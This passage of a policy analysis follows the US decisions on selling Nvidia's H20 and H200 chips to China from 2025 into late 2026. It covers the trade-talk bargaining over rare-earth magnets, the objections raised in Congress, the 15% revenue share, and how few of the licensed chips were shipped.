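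China's account is consistent with the table. On July 18, a reporter asked China's commerce ministry about the American claim. The spokesperson replied that in early July the US had already lifted the restrictions discussed in London. Washington had now "taken the initiative" to announce H20 sales, the spokesperson said, as translated in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025). Trivium China's *China denies asking for Nvidia H20 chip approval* (2025) also reads this as a claim that Washington acted alone. The ministry did not flatly deny the American claim. It had a motive for giving this version, because China would not have to give anything in return for a concession it had never requested.

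The full terms of the London framework were not public, so the two governments may have reached a private understanding on the H20. *US Treasury Secretary won't commit to sharing China trade agreement details* (Budryk, 2025) reports that Bessent would not commit to giving the terms to the House Ways and Means Committee. But if the H20 was in the deal in June, Bessent misled the Senate. It seems more likely that the administration added the H20 afterwards, as a gesture before the next round of talks, and then described it as part of the earlier bargain. Lutnick's remark on CNBC that "we told them" about the sales is consistent with that.

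Bessent's phrase "negotiating chip" raises the question of whether the US restricted the H20 in April to have something to trade. Rhodium Group notes that officials first claimed this in July. Earlier events count against the claim, since senators had called for controls in February and officials had reportedly prepared them for months, before China restricted rare earths. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on June 12 that BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy, and denied approving any to gain leverage in trade talks. His denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's account of the late-May curbs, but it could still be true of the H20, since a government can impose a control for security reasons and bargain with it later. The Geneva talks are a poor example of such bargaining because, according to Bloomberg, export controls were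 not up for negotiation there.

The evidence that lobbying led to the promise is stronger than the evidence that the trade talks did. The promise came four days after Huang met Trump, and according to the reported account, the decision was made at that meeting. Lutnick and Bessent then repeated Huang's reasoning on television. At the London talks in June, the US badly needed magnets but still kept the H20 out of the deal, so pressure over rare earths had not been enough by itself.

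Still, Huang had made much the same case in May, and the White House had refused. By July he had gained a hearing with Trump himself, but the administration had also given up other export controls in the trade talks, which made it easier to give up one more, and it wanted the truce to last. Reporting on the July 10 meeting establishes when Trump decided and who was present, but not whether he would have agreed with Huang if he had not also been trying to maintain the supply of magnets.

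## July 2025 to December 2026: objections in Congress and what became of the licenses

Within days, members of both parties objected to the promise of licenses. They disputed the administration's view of Chinese chips, and some argued that the government should not bargain with export controls at all.

### Huawei as a substitute

In a July 18 letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips China can make in volume, because the controls exist to keep China's military from developing advanced AI. By that standard, he thought the H20 was far ahead, especially in memory. He objected that Lutnick, who had called it Nvidia's "fourth-best", and Sacks, who had called it "heavily deprecated", were comparing it with the chips Americans can buy. He also doubted that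 a ban would simply send buyers to Chinese suppliers, because those suppliers could not make enough chips.

Moolenaar relied on the lower estimate of Huawei's output for 2025, about 200,000 advanced chips, which Kessler had given Congress in June. The estimate was awkward for the administration because it came from the department now promising the licenses. But Kessler was defending export controls, which gave him some reason to underestimate Huawei's output.

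Bessent's claim that China already had an "equivalent chip" is easier to defend on quality than on quantity. Gordon (2025) judged in *U.S.-China chip war* that Huawei's Ascend chips compare favorably with the chips Nvidia sells in China.

Lutnick had told CNBC that the US wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build so that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*. In August, Moolenaar proposed a stricter version of this idea, described in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025). The US would allow exports of chips only slightly better than the best China could mass-produce, and would raise the limit as Chinese chips improved. The proposal would also limit China's total AI computing power to 10%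 of America's.

The effect of such a cap would depend heavily on how officials measured computing power. Moolenaar's July letter put American deployments in 2025 at over 14 million AI chips. If all of them matched the H100 and China had no other chips, the cap would equal 1.4 million H100s. That is equivalent to about 9.4 million H20s by total processing performance, but under 1.2 million by memory bandwidth, which is fewer than the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had apparently ordered in early 2025.

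### Export controls as a bargaining chip

Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP and the Foreign Affairs Committee, argued on legal grounds in their July 27 letter that using export controls as commercial leverage defeats their purpose. Under the Export Control Reform Act, as the select committee's Democrats quote it, the US controls exports when they would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security, or when controls are needed to significantly further foreign policy.

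The passage Krishnamoorthi and Meeks quote does not forbid such bargaining, and a government could argue that obtaining magnets furthers its foreign policy. Their complaint about procedure is stronger. ECRA requires several departments to take part in export-control decisions, yet Trump had reportedly made this one by the end of an hourlong meeting with Huang. They took that as a sign that he had not consulted the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. Officials could have discussed the matter with him beforehand, but the letter gives good reason to ask whether they did.

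They also argued that the administration had misled the public either in April, when it called the H20 a security risk, or in July, when Bessent said China had an equivalent. But officials may have considered the H20 a real risk and still thought the magnets were worth more. Bessent publicly defended the exchange by saying that each side had things the other wanted. American weapons makers also need magnets, so both the chips and the magnets mattered to security.

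Five Democratic senators, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, made a similar objection and complained that the administration had not consulted Congress. They also said the H20 was more capable than Chinese-made chips. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision to Allow H20*.

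### The former officials' letter

On July 28, twenty former officials and other experts asked Lutnick to keep blocking the H20. They included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden. They expected China's military to use the chips for autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions, even though the largest buyers were "nominally civilian companies". They also warned that allies would be less willing to restrict their own exports if Washington abandoned its controls so easily.

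Nvidia replied that the H20 "will not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the administration had "full visibility and authority over every H20 transaction". But while a license application shows the government who is buying a chip, it is much harder to see what the buyer later does with it or who rents time on it. Nvidia also called the criticism inconsistent with Trump's new AI Action Plan, but the critics could cite the plan just as easily, because it says the US must stop adversaries from using American innovations in ways that undermine its security.

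The former officials also argued that each H20 used scarce resources that could have gone into chips for American developers. This argument holds for new production but has little force for the finished H20s in Nvidia's warehouses, which American developers had little reason to buy.

### The August licenses and the 15% share

The government began granting H20 licenses in August 2025. At the end of that month, Nvidia said that some Chinese customers had received licenses in recent weeks but it had not yet shipped anything under them.

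On August 11, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China in exchange for the licenses. Nvidia had not mentioned any payment in its July announcement. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that the share was an add-on to the trade truce and an opportunity to raise revenue. On August 13, Bessent suggested using the arrangement as a model for other products.

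Moolenaar objected that the share gave the government an incentive to license technology that would improve Chinese AI. Krishnamoorthi said it showed China and American allies that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". The share is hard to explain on security grounds. Paying the US Treasury does not make an H20 in China any less dangerous, and there would be no security reason to require a license if the chip were harmless.

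The legal objection rests on the Constitution, which forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State," and on ECRA, which bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application. The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, so the share was neither a tax nor a fee, although they could hardly refuse if they wanted the licenses. It could also argue that chips made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China are not exported from any American state, which would help with the constitutional objection but not the one under ECRA. Nvidia said in August that the government had not published a regulation to put the share into effect.

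When Trump later allowed sales of the H200, the government collected its share through a 25% tariff on chips brought into the US before shipment to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An import duty fits the Constitution's wording better than a share of export revenue.

### Beijing discourages buyers

While Washington was settling its price for the licenses, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Michael Kratsios, one of the White House's leads on AI policy, had suggested that Nvidia chips could contain location tracking to prevent smuggling. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 posed security risks. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches". A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced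 or safe. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned companies against using Nvidia's chips in government-related work.

Huang said the discouragement surprised him. He told reporters in Taiwan that China had "requested and urged us to secure licenses for the H20s for some time" (quoted by Zafar in *NVIDIA CEO Huang Breaks Silence On Talks With Trump*). The Chinese commerce ministry, by contrast, said Washington had acted on its own initiative. Both accounts could be true, since Chinese officials may have pressed Nvidia for the chips without asking for them in the trade talks. Huang also had an interest in presenting the sales as something both governments wanted.

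On the same trip, he thanked the Trump administration for approving the licenses. But in late September he avoided a direct answer when asked whether the government was granting Nvidia's applications, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* (2025).

Wang did not believe that government guidance would stop Chinese technology companies from buying, because they badly needed chips for their AI. Nvidia's results did not bear him out:

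| Nvidia's quarter | H20 sales | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 to April 27, 2025 | $4.6 billion | All before the license requirement |
| April 28 to July 27, 2025 | about $650 million | To a customer outside China |
| July 28 to October 26, 2025 | about $50 million | After the first licenses |

The sale outside China let Nvidia release $180 million of the reserves from its first-quarter charge.

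In August, Kress said Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the third quarter if geopolitical problems eased. In November she said large orders had never come, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Those two causes are hard to separate, because Beijing's pressure also helped Nvidia's Chinese competitors. But companies had rushed to register for H20s in July, before the public campaign against the chip, which suggests Beijing's pressure mattered more than any sudden improvement in Chinese chips.

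The 15% share therefore had little revenue to apply to. The government would have received $1.2 billion on the $8 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia had once expected for its second quarter, but at most $7.5 million on sales of $50 million.

### From the H20 to the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the US would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The chip has faster memory than the H100 and the same computing power, which is nearly seven times that of the H20. Reuters reports that the decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, so it had much the same background as the July promise.

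The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had restricted the H20 by notice to Nvidia, but it put the new policy into a published rule. From January 2026 it would review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists the conditions. An applicant must show that the exports will not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers, which was the former officials' worry about supply. The Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the US must test the chips.

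Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the H200 decision with a bill called the AI OVERWATCH Act. His draft would have required the government to notify Congress of any chip sales to adversaries if the chips were at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

The committee approved the bill 42–2 in January 2026, with one member voting present. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, the bill requires a license for exports above one threshold and prohibits exports to countries of concern above a higher one. Congress could block a license by joint resolution, but the president can veto such a resolution, so blocking a sale he wanted would normally take two-thirds of both chambers.

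Sacks opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying it would handicap Trump's strategy toward China. Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present, worried that the bill would turn Congress into a regulator and that reviews at the end of the licensing process could delay production. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Mast and Moolenaar were still urging Congress on December 4, 2026, to pass export-control legislation by the end of the year.

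### Licenses without deliveries

On November 19, 2026, Mast used a power under ECRA to publish some of the normally confidential license applications. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee also said some of Nvidia's applications relied on companies that might be fronts for chip smuggling.

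These figures cover both Nvidia and AMD. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". The figures therefore exclude the H20 licenses of August 2025. Moolenaar had asked Lutnick in July 2025 how many H20s would go to China and to whom, and the approvals that Mast published do not settle that question.

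Few of the newly licensed chips had reached China by July 2026, when Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments of H200s and equivalent chips were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then rose, and in the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200. That was about half of what it had earned from the H20 in the weeks before the April 2025 notice.

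On November 17, Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing had again restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

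By then Congress was also investigating how the administration had handled chip exports. Huang resigned in November, returned as chief executive 11 days later with Trump's help, and testified to House committees on December 1 and to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He named Trump and Lutnick as his main contacts in the administration and said he could not recall whether he had deleted messages with them, according to *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026). Lutnick is due to testify publicly before the Senate committee on December 17.
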